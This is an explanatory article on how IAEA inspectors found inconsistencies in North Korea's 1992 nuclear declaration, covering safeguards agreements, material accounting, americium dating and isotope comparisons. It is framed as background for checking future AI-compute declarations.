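# False nuclear declarations in North Korea, Iraq and Iran, and what checking AI-compute declarations would need

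## How the IAEA checks a state's nuclear declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that inspects nuclear material to check that governments do not turn it into weapons. Its inspectors start from a declaration, a state's formal statement of what nuclear material it holds and what it has done with it. North Korea, Iraq and Iran each gave declarations that measurements, documents or later admissions contradicted. How those contradictions were found is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because an international AI agreement might require states or companies to declare their computing power, and somebody would have to check those declarations.

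### Who declares what

The duty to declare comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The five parties that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, agrees to accept safeguards. This is the IAEA's term for the technical measures it uses to check that states keep their promises.

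North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 12 December 1985, according to an IAEA fact sheet. It already had a 1977 agreement with the agency for a research reactor and a small test assembly. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson, 2020) explains that an item-specific agreement of this kind covers only the materials and facilities it lists, while the comprehensive agreement that the NPT requires covers all of a state's nuclear material, existing and future. North Korea had 18 months to conclude a comprehensive agreement and took until 1992. These agreements follow a standard model, so this section uses North Korea's, which the IAEA has published, as its example.

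Under Article 62, the state must send the agency an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards. The report describes the state's stock on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and is due within thirty days of that date. North Korea's agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, so its report was due by 30 May; it arrived on 4 May. After the initial report, a state keeps accounting and operating records, reports every change in its stock, and gives the agency the design of each facility. These procedures do not cover ore that is still being mined or processed.

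An initial report lists the nuclear material a state has on one day. The report has no verified history, because no outsider measured the state's material before then. Inspectors therefore also ask how the state came to have the material, and the problems in North Korea began with its answers to that question.

### The material

Nuclear material here means mainly uranium and plutonium. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily when a neutron of any speed hits it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched when that share is 20 percent or more, and the IAEA classes it as usable in an explosive device without further enrichment.

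Nearly all plutonium is made in reactors, when a uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel captures a neutron and becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of that plutonium captures more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and heavier isotopes, so the mix of isotopes depends on how long the reactor ran and at what power. Used fuel contains this plutonium, leftover uranium and fission products, which are the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. Reprocessing separates these materials chemically. It produces plutonium and waste, and the waste contains traces of the fuel that was processed.

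The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive from roughly that amount. It estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to make weapon components from plutonium metal, and one to three months if the plutonium were still inside used fuel.

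### Inspections and the route to the Security Council

The agreement provides for three types of inspection, with different purposes and different rights of access.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc (Article 71) | Check the initial report and later changes; check material crossing the border | Any place where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material; notified places for imports and exports | One week; 24 hours for imports and exports |
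| Routine (Article 72) | Compare reports with records; check the location, identity, quantity and composition of material | Agreed "strategic points", and the records | 24 hours or one week, depending on the facility |
| Special (Article 73) | Follow up a report of unusual events such as a loss, or act when the state's information is inadequate | Further information and places, after consultation | As promptly as possible after consultation |

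Special inspections let the agency go beyond the places a state has chosen to show. Under Article 77, however, the agency and the state must first consult, and the agency obtains access "in agreement with" the state. A government that objects can take the question to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that directs the agency, and then to arbitration. To prevent endless delay, Article 18 lets the Board decide that an action is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it at once, even if a dispute is unresolved. If the Board then finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, Article 19 lets it report the matter to the UN Security Council.

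The IAEA went through this whole sequence with North Korea in early 1993, as its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) recounts. On 9 February Hans Blix, then Director General, asked North Korea for additional records and access to two sites under Article 73(b) of the safeguards agreement, which the agency had never used before (International Peace Institute, 2010). On 25 February the Board declared the access essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Blix replied that the safeguards agreement stayed in force during the three months' notice the treaty requires, but no inspectors got in. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and found, under Article 19, that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion. It reported this to all member states, the Security Council and the General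 Assembly.

The matter then became political. In resolution 825, the UN Security Council asked Blix to report back, and he was still sending updates that autumn, including the IAEA's *Addendum dated 11 October 1993 to the report by the Director General* (1993).

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what the state has declared is true, and complete if the state has declared everything it had to. The IAEA itself sometimes conflates the two. Its *Report by the Director General*, which followed North Korea's disabling of the agency's surveillance measures, explains "completeness and correctness" as meaning that North Korea has declared all the material subject to safeguards, which is only completeness.

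Correctness is easier to check than completeness because inspectors can verify each item a state declares. If a state lists 50 fuel rods in a pond, an inspector can count them and measure a few. If the state omits something, the declaration gives inspectors no location to check. Finding one undeclared gram of nuclear material is enough to disprove completeness, but no number of clean visits can rule out undeclared material in a building nobody has visited. The IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for what its glossary calls "credible assurances".

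For two decades, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. The discovery of Iraq's hidden program in 1991 showed that this approach could miss undeclared activities. The agency already had a legal basis for looking further. Article 2 of comprehensive safeguards agreements gives it the right and the obligation to see that safeguards apply to all the material in a state's peaceful activities. Carlson also reads these agreements as giving the agency authority to investigate possible violations at undeclared places. But inspectors lacked routine access to such places, and states later negotiated an Additional Protocol to widen it.

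### A small material balance

The basic tool for checking correctness is bookkeeping. The state divides its facilities into areas, and for each area it compares what the books imply should be there with what a physical stocktaking finds. The entry on the term by the European Nuclear Society's *material unaccounted for* defines the result in one line, as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. In full:

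material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a hypothetical reprocessing plant begins the year with 12 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 kilograms in used fuel and ships out 95. It should have 17 kilograms left, according to its records. If staff measure only 16.4 kilograms, the 0.6-kilogram difference is the material unaccounted for.

Material can be unaccounted for even if nobody stole it, because every term in the sum is a measurement or an estimate with some error. Scales drift, and a laboratory sample may not represent the tank it came from. Plutonium also stays behind in pipes and filters. The IAEA calls this material hold-up, and some of it plates onto the walls of fixed piping and comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. Staff estimate hold-up from models that are less certain than ordinary measurements. Because of all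 these errors, a plant that reported a difference of exactly zero every year would deserve a closer look.

Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. The IAEA expects a plutonium reprocessing plant to close its balance with a relative standard deviation of 1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 25 percent for a separate waste store. For the 100 kilograms that came in, 1 percent is 1 kilogram. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of balances will fall within 1 kilogram of zero when no material is missing, so a gap of 0.6 kilograms means little. A gap of 4 kilograms would be four standard deviations from zero, which measurement error would almost never produce. Under Article 30, the agency's technical conclusion states the amount of material unaccounted for over a period and the limits of accuracy of that amount.

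The method is less sensitive in larger plants. With 800 kilograms going through, one standard deviation is 8 kilograms, a whole significant quantity. The method is also weaker when material is removed slowly. If the operator of the smaller plant removes half a kilogram in each of 16 accounting periods, the total reaches 8 kilograms, but no single balance looks odd. Random errors partly cancel over the 16 periods, giving a combined standard deviation of 4 kilograms (the square root of 16, times 1). The missing 8 kilograms would therefore be two standard deviations, which is suspicious but well short of proof. Errors from a scale that always reads slightly wrong would not cancel at all.

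A dishonest operator can also falsify the inputs to the material balance. The IAEA's glossary lists methods such as overstating shipments and discards, understating production, borrowing material from another facility during an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. The balance covers only recorded material, so it shows no discrepancy if neither the incoming fuel nor the plutonium taken from it is recorded.

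### Why a false history is hard to keep up

To detect the unrecorded fuel, inspectors need a different method, which they used in every case that follows. They work out what a state's declared activities should have produced and compare that with the evidence. If a state says it ran a reactor for a certain time and reprocessed the fuel once, the plutonium should have a certain weight and mixture of isotopes, the waste should match the plutonium, and the operating logs should match both. The time since separation also leaves a trace in the plutonium. A false declaration has to be consistent with all of this evidence at once.

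Suppose a reactor makes one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, and the state declares 3,000 megawatt-days. The fuel should then have contained 3 kilograms of plutonium. The state presents 2 kilograms of product and inspectors find another 0.1 kilograms in the waste, so 0.9 kilograms is missing. Officials could change the reactor log to 2,100 megawatt-days to make the weights agree, but that wouldn't change the composition of the plutonium they presented. Plutonium from less irradiated fuel contains a smaller share of plutonium-240, so if the samples fit 3,000 megawatt-days, the new log is wrong. The officials could answer that the samples came from different fuel, but inspectors would then ask where the rest of that fuel is.

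A state that falsifies its records cannot easily change the isotopes in its existing material to match, short of blending in other material, whose history it would then have to explain too. It also has to guess in advance what the inspectors can measure.

When the evidence contradicts the declaration, the declaration may be false, but the error may also be in the laboratory result or in an assumption about how the reactor behaved. Agreement shows only that the declared history could have produced the evidence. The samples would not reveal a second reactor that shared no fuel, staff or waste tanks with the declared one.

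### Inconsistent, false, or hiding a weapons program

Inconsistency and falsehood are separate findings that need different evidence, though people often treat them as one accusation. A declaration is inconsistent when its statements and the measurements cannot all be right. A logbook and a laboratory result may be enough to show this, but the cause may be a lost record or a careless clerk. To show that a declaration is false, inspectors have to identify an untrue statement in it, and they usually need further evidence to determine which of the conflicting statements or measurements is wrong. Proving a statement false does not establish how much nuclear material is involved or what the state's motive was.

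The evidence that a nuclear program is meant for weapons lies largely in warhead designs, explosives tests or military orders. Undeclared plutonium makes a weapons program more likely but does not prove that one exists. A state could also do a good deal of warhead design without using nuclear material, while accurately declaring all the material it has. The IAEA can act without proving purpose, because Article 28 sets its objective as detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown".

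The events of 1993 show how easily the findings can be confused with one another. In January, IAEA officials told North Korea that, with the inconsistencies unexplained, they could not rule out undeclared reprocessing or additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". A few grams might come from a laboratory experiment, whereas the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as a significant quantity. In March, Blix reported North Korea to the Board for non-compliance, which consisted of refusing access and failing to cooperate, and the Board confirmed the finding on 1 April. Carlson wrote in 2020 that the IAEA "found North Korea had failed to declare a quantity of plutonium", which is more than the IAEA claimed in its April 1993 report.

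## North Korea 1992: the plutonium samples

Until North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992, the IAEA officially knew of only one small research reactor and a test assembly there. The report added a working reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, a fuel factory, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from the agency's official history). Most of these facilities were at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang.

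Hans Blix toured the sites from 11 to 16 May. Officials told him that the laboratory had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in a single reprocessing campaign in the spring of 1990. They said the plutonium came from a few rods removed from the 5-megawatt reactor because their metal casing was damaged. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), by David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, is the fullest public account of this declaration and the tests on it. It draws on interviews with IAEA and US officials, most of them unnamed.

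Accounts of the quantity of plutonium differ. According to Albright, North Korea declared that the rods held about 130 grams, of which it recovered 90 and lost 40 to waste and equipment. The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, gives 62 grams recovered between March and May 1990 from 86 broken rods that held about 90 grams. The 90 grams is the amount recovered in Albright's account but the amount in the rods in Lewis's. The loss is about 31 percent in both accounts, which Albright considers high but possible for a plant that has just started up. In either account, the plutonium recovered was about 1 percent of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

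The building looked too large for such an amount. *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a North Korean negotiator, Li Sam Ro, who called the facility "not a plant, not a factory" but a small experimental device. It was 180 meters long and six stories high, though Blix found it only about 80 percent built, with 40 percent of its equipment installed. North Korea said it had gone from a laboratory experiment in the 1970s to this plant without building a pilot plant first. Some Western officials thought this was possible, while others suspected there was a pilot plant that nobody had found.

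### What the inspectors sampled

North Korea had committed itself to one campaign, at one time, using one small group of rods. Inspectors could test each of these claims on material inside the laboratory, and they collected several kinds:

- the separated plutonium that North Korea presented as its product;
- material left in the equipment at different steps of the process;
- different types of nuclear waste;
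- environmental samples, here smears wiped from surfaces inside and beside the glove boxes.

Glove boxes are sealed cabinets that workers reach into through gloves fixed in the walls. The ones in question stood at the end of the process, where workers turned the purified plutonium solution into a solid oxide. Any plutonium the plant finished would have passed through them and left traces.

The plant's operators were willing to provide waste samples but had no equipment ready to collect them. Technicians had to improvise a way to reach the highly radioactive fission-product waste, and North Korean officials later told the IAEA that some of the technicians had received excessive doses of radiation. In a history published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, a speaker named Demetrius recalled that the inspectors felt uneasy about the huge buildings and took a lot of samples.

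The IAEA had only recently begun taking smears. Its inspectors first used environmental monitoring in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, according to a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reproduced by The Black Vault. Albright says the particle analysis could detect as little as several femtograms of plutonium. A femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram, or about 2.5 million plutonium atoms.

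The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria, analyzed the samples together with affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States. In July 1992 the results began to conflict with the declaration.

### Dating the plutonium with americium

Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes americium along with the fission products, so freshly purified plutonium should contain almost none. The americium then builds up at a known rate, so a laboratory can measure it and calculate when the plutonium was separated.

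The calculation needs two decay constants. Call them p for plutonium-241 and a for americium-241; each is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the half-life in years. Suppose that the purified material starts with N atoms of plutonium-241 and no americium. After t years, N × e^(−pt) atoms of plutonium-241 remain. The americium gains one atom for every plutonium-241 atom that decays, while losing some of its own atoms to decay, which gives

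americium atoms = N × p/(p − a) × (e^(−at) − e^(−pt))

Dividing this by the remaining plutonium-241 gives R, the atom ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241:

R = p/(p − a) × (e^((p − a)t) − 1)

Solving for the time since separation:

t = ln(1 + R(p − a)/p) / (p − a)

N cancels, so the result does not depend on the size of the sample or on how much plutonium-241 the fuel originally contained.

With half-lives of about 14.3 years for plutonium-241 and 433 years for americium-241, p is 0.0485 and a is 0.0016. Multiplying a ratio of 0.156 by (p − a)/p gives 0.151. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.141, and dividing that by p − a, which is 0.0469, gives 3.0 years. Albright used older half-lives of 13.2 and 458 years, so the table shows the ratios for both sets. IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group opposed to nuclear weapons, dates the IAEA's analysis to July 1992,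 and the middle column counts back from then. All the ratios are illustrations, not the IAEA's measurements.

| Years since separation | Date of separation | R, current half-lives | R, half-lives in Albright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mid-1991 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 2 | mid-1990 | 0.102 | 0.111 |
| 3 | mid-1989 | 0.156 | 0.170 |

The choice of half-lives matters little here. The older pair makes a three-year-old sample look about three months too young, which is not enough to move a separation from mid-1989 to the spring of 1990. Albright's formula ignores the decay of the americium, which simplifies it to t = ln(1 + R)/p. Over three years, this changes the calculated age by less than three days.

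If North Korea had separated plutonium only between March and May 1990, every glove-box sample analyzed in July 1992 should have had a ratio of about 0.11 to 0.12. According to Albright, the IAEA's results instead fitted separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. IPPNW reports the same three years, though it mentions samples from "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control. In an April 1993 briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix spoke of "several" operations without dating them, so outsiders know the years only second-hand.

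### What could make the dates wrong

The method assumes that reprocessing removed all the americium. If some remained, the plutonium looks older than it is. A leftover ratio of 0.05, for example, adds one year to the apparent age, no matter how long the sample is kept. A poorly run campaign in 1990 could therefore have produced plutonium that appeared to date from 1989.

Leftover americium cannot make plutonium look younger, so it does not explain the 1991 date. For that date, someone would have had to remove americium after the declared campaign ended. Fresh reprocessing would do this, but so would purifying the same plutonium again, because the ratio dates the last time anyone separated plutonium from americium. A skeptic could therefore attribute the 1989 date to incomplete separation and the 1991 date to later purification, but that purification would also be an operation North Korea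 had not declared.

If a sample contains plutonium from two campaigns, its ratio is the average of their ratios, weighted by how much plutonium-241 each contributes. Suppose half the plutonium-241 in a smear is one year old, with a ratio of 0.050, and half is three years old, with a ratio of 0.156. The smear's ratio is 0.103, which corresponds to an age of 2.0 years. In July 1992, such a mixture of material from 1989 and 1991 would have looked like material from 1990, the year North Korea had declared.

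Mixing plutonium from different campaigns can hide some of them, but it cannot make a single campaign produce a range of dates. Mixing also makes a sample dated to 1990 weak evidence of work in that year. This hardly mattered, since North Korea had admitted to the 1990 campaign, but the dates before and after it were harder to reconcile with its account.

Albright also points out that the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents after converting the plutonium to oxide, which could have distorted the dates. The residue would look too young if a solvent removed more americium than plutonium, and too old if it removed more plutonium. In principle, uneven cleaning could have made plutonium separated at one time appear to come from several different years. The IAEA checked by taking samples from nearby areas where the operators had never used solvents, and found the same type of inconsistencies.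 This is a good answer to the objection, although Albright still describes the dating results as "not incontrovertible".

### Plutonium and waste that did not match

The americium results were evidence of when North Korea had separated plutonium. The laboratories also compared isotopic ratios, the relative amounts of different isotopes of one element, to find out whether all the plutonium came from the same fuel.

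These ratios reflect how the fuel was irradiated, because the share of plutonium-240 rises with time and power in the reactor. Reprocessing does not change that share, because it separates elements by their chemistry, and isotopes of the same element are chemically almost identical. Most of the plutonium in a dissolved batch of fuel goes into the product and a little goes into the waste, but both portions have the same mixture of isotopes. Two years in storage barely changes the mixture, because plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 have half-lives of thousands of years.

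The share of plutonium-240 should therefore have been the same in the product that North Korea presented, the traces in its waste and the residue in its glove boxes. Albright reports that the share in the waste and in the glove boxes differed from that in the product. He gives neither the size nor the direction of the difference, so outsiders cannot redo the comparison. In its formal report of April 1993, the IAEA called the product and the waste "mutually inconsistent", and inconsistent with a single campaign.

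Blix described the problem to the Security Council as "two gloves which don't match". The composition of the waste implied that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the composition of the plutonium implied that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. The missing waste would be harder to hide than the plutonium. According to Blix, a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste.

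An innocent mismatch between the waste and the product is possible if the plant processed its rods in several small batches, some more irradiated than others, and lost a larger fraction of the plutonium in the first runs, while its operators were still learning. The waste would then contain more plutonium from the early batches and the product more from the later ones. For example, if the plant processed two batches of 65 grams of plutonium, the first with 2 percent plutonium-240 and the second with 3 percent, and lost half of the first and an eighth of the second, the waste would average 2.2 percent plutonium-240 and the product 2.6 percent. This could happen in a single, truthfully declared campaign. Batch records would show whether it had, but North Korea provided few operating records of any kind.

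Even when a mismatch is certain, it does not show how much plutonium is missing. A drop of waste from a campaign that yielded ten grams can have exactly the same isotopic ratios as a drop from one that yielded ten kilograms, so the IAEA could not tell whether grams or kilograms were missing.

### How long the fuel had been in the reactor

The isotopes also conflicted with the declared history of the fuel. The reactor's operating history was already in dispute before inspections began. According to a report quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1992), a North Korean official said the reactor had run intermittently, while Robert Gates, the US Director of Central Intelligence, testified that it had run continuously for several years.

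Engineers measure irradiation as burn-up, the heat released per metric ton of fuel, in megawatt-days. Albright took the relation between burn-up and isotopes from unclassified US government studies of gas-cooled graphite reactors fueled with natural uranium, like this one. The last column follows from his estimates.

| Burn-up (megawatt-days per ton) | Share of plutonium-240 | Plutonium per ton of fuel |
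|---|---|---|
| 300–330 | 2.25–2.5% | 0.27–0.30 kg |
| 400 | about 3% | about 0.35 kg |
| 600 | 4.3% | about 0.5 kg |
| 800 | 5.6% | about 0.7 kg |

The IAEA's plutonium samples contained slightly more than 97.5 percent plutonium-239, which Albright equates with 2.25 to 2.5 percent plutonium-240. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, gives 2.44 percent. On these figures, the fuel had a burn-up of 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea had declared, and more irradiation produces more plutonium in every rod.

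The public figures allow a rough check. A rod weighed about 6.2 kilograms, so the 86 rods in Lewis's account weighed about 530 kilograms. If they held 90 grams of plutonium, and the reactor made about 0.9 grams for each megawatt-day, their burn-up was only about 190 megawatt-days per tonne, far below the value from the isotopes. If they held the 130 grams that Albright reports, the burn-up was about 270, which removes most of the discrepancy. How strong the contradiction is depends on details of the declaration that only the IAEA and North Korea had in full. The IAEA concluded that the product was inconsistent with the declared irradiation.

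If North Korea reprocessed only the rods it declared, it would have understated its plutonium by about 60 grams. At a burn-up of 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne, the 530 kilograms of declared fuel would have contained about 150 grams of plutonium, and North Korea declared 90 grams. For the understatement to reach kilograms, it would have had to reprocess many more rods than it declared.

### North Korea's explanations

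North Korea attributed the mismatch between product and waste to its experiment in the 1970s. Scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from fuel irradiated in the Soviet-supplied IRT research reactor, and North Korea said the waste from that work had become mixed with the waste from 1990. Albright dates the experiment to 1975, and Blix was told 1975 to 1977. Albright also dates the IRT's startup to 1975, which leaves very little time to irradiate fuel. A history published by Brookings (2016) dates the startup to around 1967, which fits North Korea's account better.

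The explanation is physically reasonable for the waste tanks. Fuel from a different reactor would have had a different mixture of isotopes, and a small amount of it could shift the ratios in a tank enough for a laboratory to detect. The explanation is much weaker for the glove boxes, which were part of the new plant and handled purified plutonium at the end of the process. Old waste poured into a storage tank had no obvious way of getting there.

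If some plutonium from 1975 did reach the glove boxes, though, it would have been 17 years old by July 1992, with an americium ratio of about 1.26. Even if it supplied only 5 percent of the plutonium-241 in a smear, it would make material from mid-1990 look about a year older than it was. Contamination could therefore produce an apparent separation in 1989 but not one in 1991, because adding old material never makes a sample look younger.

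North Korea responded to the finding about irradiation by saying that the IAEA had not properly allowed for variations within the reactor. An IAEA official told Albright that North Korea meant the reactor's first years, when a lopsided pattern of control rods, which absorb neutrons, had reduced the neutron flux on one side of the core. Fuel rods from different positions would then have had very different irradiation histories, and an average for the whole core would be a poor guide to a few damaged rods.

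This explanation has some merit, because even in normal operation, fuel at the center of such a core reaches several times the burn-up of fuel near the edge. Albright adds that impurities in the fuel might have made the asymmetry worse. Some US and IAEA officials accepted that a few of the inconsistencies would disappear if North Korea's description of how the reactor had run was true. But North Korea gave the agency no operating records to support that description.

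Uneven irradiation might explain why some of the residue in the glove boxes had a different share of plutonium-240 from the product, if workers had handled several batches of rods with different irradiation. But it doesn't affect the americium dates. The ratio starts near zero at separation whether the fuel came from the middle of the core or the edge, and N, the initial amount of plutonium-241, cancels out of the formula. Neither of North Korea's explanations accounts for plutonium that appeared to have been purified in 1991. Albright's sources also identified the glove-box measurements as the ones that could not be explained away.

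North Korea also denied that there was anything to explain. On 16 March 1993 its Minister of Atomic Energy, Choi Hak Gun, wrote to Blix about "inconsistencies" that "do not exist". He claimed that in their meetings Blix had promised a review and conceded that inspectors could make mistakes. Blix told the Security Council that errors in initial reports are common and that the two sides had cleared up some minor ones. He said that talks in Vienna in February had produced useful data on the reactor but had not resolved the serious inconsistencies.

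### A few tens of grams, or kilograms

IAEA inspectors worked out two histories that might fit their results. In the first, which was close to North Korea's own story about old waste, the country had reprocessed more fuel from the IRT research reactor than it admitted. This would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of extra plutonium. In the second, North Korea had removed additional rods from the 5-megawatt reactor and reprocessed them in the Radiochemical Laboratory, possibly obtaining several kilograms.

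The larger scenario more easily explains what the inspectors found in the glove boxes. Repeated reprocessing campaigns on fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor would leave residues of different ages there, and rods removed at different times would contain different proportions of plutonium-240. Extra IRT fuel would produce the same results only if North Korea had put it, or the plutonium from it, through the new plant. That is possible, but it requires assuming another undeclared step.

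The larger scenario, however, would have required a lot of fuel. At about 0.28 kilograms of plutonium per ton, even 3 kilograms would have taken more than ten tons, or some 1,700 of the core's roughly 8,000 rods. North Korea insisted that virtually the whole first core was still in the reactor. Smears from glove boxes could not test that claim. The evidence needed to test it was in the fuel itself and at two suspected waste sites that North Korea would not let the inspectors examine.

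## North Korea after 1992: the amount that was never established

Two kinds of evidence, waste and fuel, could show how much extra plutonium the inconsistencies of 1992 represented. A few tens of grams would have left little of either unaccounted for, while several kilograms would have left a large volume of liquid waste and a gap in the history of the reactor's fuel. The IAEA pursued the waste first.

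### Two waste sites and a buried floor

In the fall of 1992, member states began giving the agency information about two sites near the Radiochemical Laboratory. US satellites had photographed both sites over many years. Albright describes one as an outdoor installation that seemed to belong to the IRT research reactor. Early photographs show a concrete structure with round and square holes for liquid and solid waste, a layout typical of Soviet-supplied research reactors. In later photographs, earth and landscaping cover it. North Korea's declared waste store nearby was new and barely used, which is odd for a complex that had run a research reactor for well over a decade.

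The other site was a building 50 meters long, about 150 meters east of the laboratory and behind a small ridge. Early photographs show two stories, but later ones show only one because someone had piled earth around the lower story. Two trenches, possibly for pipes, had connected the building to the laboratory. A US official told Albright that North Korea camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began.

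The waste from separating several kilograms of plutonium would have needed a store about the size of the long building. Blix put the waste at 200 cubic meters per kilogram, so 3 kilograms would have left 600 cubic meters, enough to fill a basement 50 meters long, 6 meters wide and 2 meters deep. The outdoor site mattered more if North Korea had separated a smaller amount, by reprocessing extra fuel from the research reactor.

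Inspectors had already been inside the long building, which was under military control. North Korea had invited the agency to visit any site, and officials made two brief visits, on 11 and 14 September 1992. They found that the first site had nothing to do with nuclear work. The second site was the long building. The inspectors had not yet received the intelligence about it, saw no sign of a basement and carried no equipment that could have detected one. They could truthfully report seeing a one-story building, but they learned nothing about the floor below.

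### The objections, and the break in 1993

When the agency asked to return and take samples from under the floor, North Korea refused. It said both sites were military and non-nuclear, and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. It argued that agreeing would confirm espionage and set a precedent for inspecting military sites.

These objections were serious, because the third party was a hostile power with its own reasons for wanting to see inside North Korean bases, and trenches in a photograph need not contain pipes. But the dispute began with the IAEA's own samples, and the photographs only showed its officials where to look. By the IAEA's account, the officials explained in January 1993 that the samples had cast doubt on the initial report, so they could not ignore what they knew about the two sites. Blix said a site could not be exempt from inspection just because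 it was military, and in March he offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples.

The formal break took less than two months. On 9 February 1993, Blix requested a special inspection and attached a list of the main inconsistencies. When talks in Vienna failed to resolve them, the Board demanded access on 25 February and asked for a report within a month.

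Blix proposed a mission that would reach Pyongyang on 16 March. On 9 March, North Korea went into a "state of semi-war" because of Team Spirit, a joint US and South Korean military exercise, and Choi Hak Gun, the Minister of Atomic Energy, postponed the inspectors' visit. On 12 March the government gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, blaming American nuclear threats and the agency's partiality. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, days before it would have taken effect, but did not open the two sites.

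### From isotopes to kilograms

Without the waste, analysts had to estimate the amount of plutonium from the fuel. Albright multiplied the plutonium in each tonne of fuel by the number of tonnes North Korea might have removed.

For the first number, he used the midpoint of 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms per tonne, the range corresponding to the samples' burn-up of 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne.

The samples do not show the number of tonnes, so for that he relied on a shutdown of the reactor in 1989. Operators have to shut this reactor down to unload fuel, so a long shutdown gave them an opportunity to replace the core. Les Aspin, the US Secretary of Defense, said in December 1993 that the shutdown had lasted 100 days. A US official later told Albright that Aspin's figure was rough and that the shutdown had lasted closer to 70 days.

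Albright used Calder Hall, a British reactor of similar design, to estimate how much of the North Korean core could have been replaced in a 70-day shutdown. One machine at Calder Hall could unload about 120 rods a day. At that rate, a single machine would have taken about 65 days to empty the North Korean core and another 30 to 65 to refill it. In 70 days, one machine could therefore have replaced half to two thirds of the core. Two machines, working in half the time, could have replaced all of it.

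| | Fuel removed | Rods | Plutonium in the fuel | Plutonium recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | about 0.45 tonnes | about 70 | 0.13 kg | 0.09 kg |
| Half the core in 1989 | 25 tonnes | about 4,000 | 7 kg | 6 kg |
| Whole core in 1989 | 50 tonnes | about 8,000 | 14 kg | 13 kg |

Albright inferred the tonnage and rod count in the first row from the declared plutonium. The recovered amounts in the other two rows are based on an assumed 10 percent loss at the plant. Either amount would be roughly 70 to 140 times what North Korea declared, and Albright considered it enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

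The shutdown also fits the americium results, since fuel removed in 1989 could have gone through the laboratory in stages until 1991. But it proves only that North Korea had the opportunity to remove fuel. The reactor had trouble in its early years and may have needed repairs. North Korea also had to stop it to remove the damaged rods it declared, although one machine could have removed 70 rods in less than a day.

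The upper figure of 14 kilograms looks too high. To produce that much, the reactor would have had to average 55 percent of full power from 1986 through 1989, and a US official said it ran poorly for the first year and a half. Operators who change only part of a core usually take the most irradiated fuel first, so the samples may represent the rods with the most plutonium. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) cites a later estimate, from a book edited by Albright and Kevin O'Neill, that the average burn-up in 1989 was 185 megawatt-days per tonne. At that level, the whole core would have held only about 8 kilograms.

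In 1993 the CIA leaked its assessment that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two weapons. Albright warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

### The unloading of 1994

The fuel still in the reactor offered a more direct test. North Korea said nearly all of it had been there since 1986. The IAEA wanted to take a few hundred rods from chosen positions and measure whether they had been irradiated for eight years or only for the five years since 1989.

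The rods' positions mattered because irradiation is uneven across the core. Suppose that eight years would bring a central rod to a burn-up of 900 megawatt-days per tonne and an edge rod to 300, and that the five years after 1989 account for two thirds of each figure. A rod measuring 600 would then indicate a replaced core if inspectors knew it came from the center. If they did not know its position, it could equally have spent all eight years halfway between the center and the edge. If North Korea had changed only part of the core, a map of the rods would also have shown a sudden step in burn-up between neighboring channels. To detect a complete change, inspectors would also have needed to know the reactor's power history well, and US intelligence did not know it precisely for the early years.

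North Korea shut the reactor down in April 1994, and on 12 May it told the agency that it had already begun unloading the fuel rods. It let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but not select rods. Later that month it offered samples from the storage pond, which the agency refused because nobody would know where in the core those rods had been.

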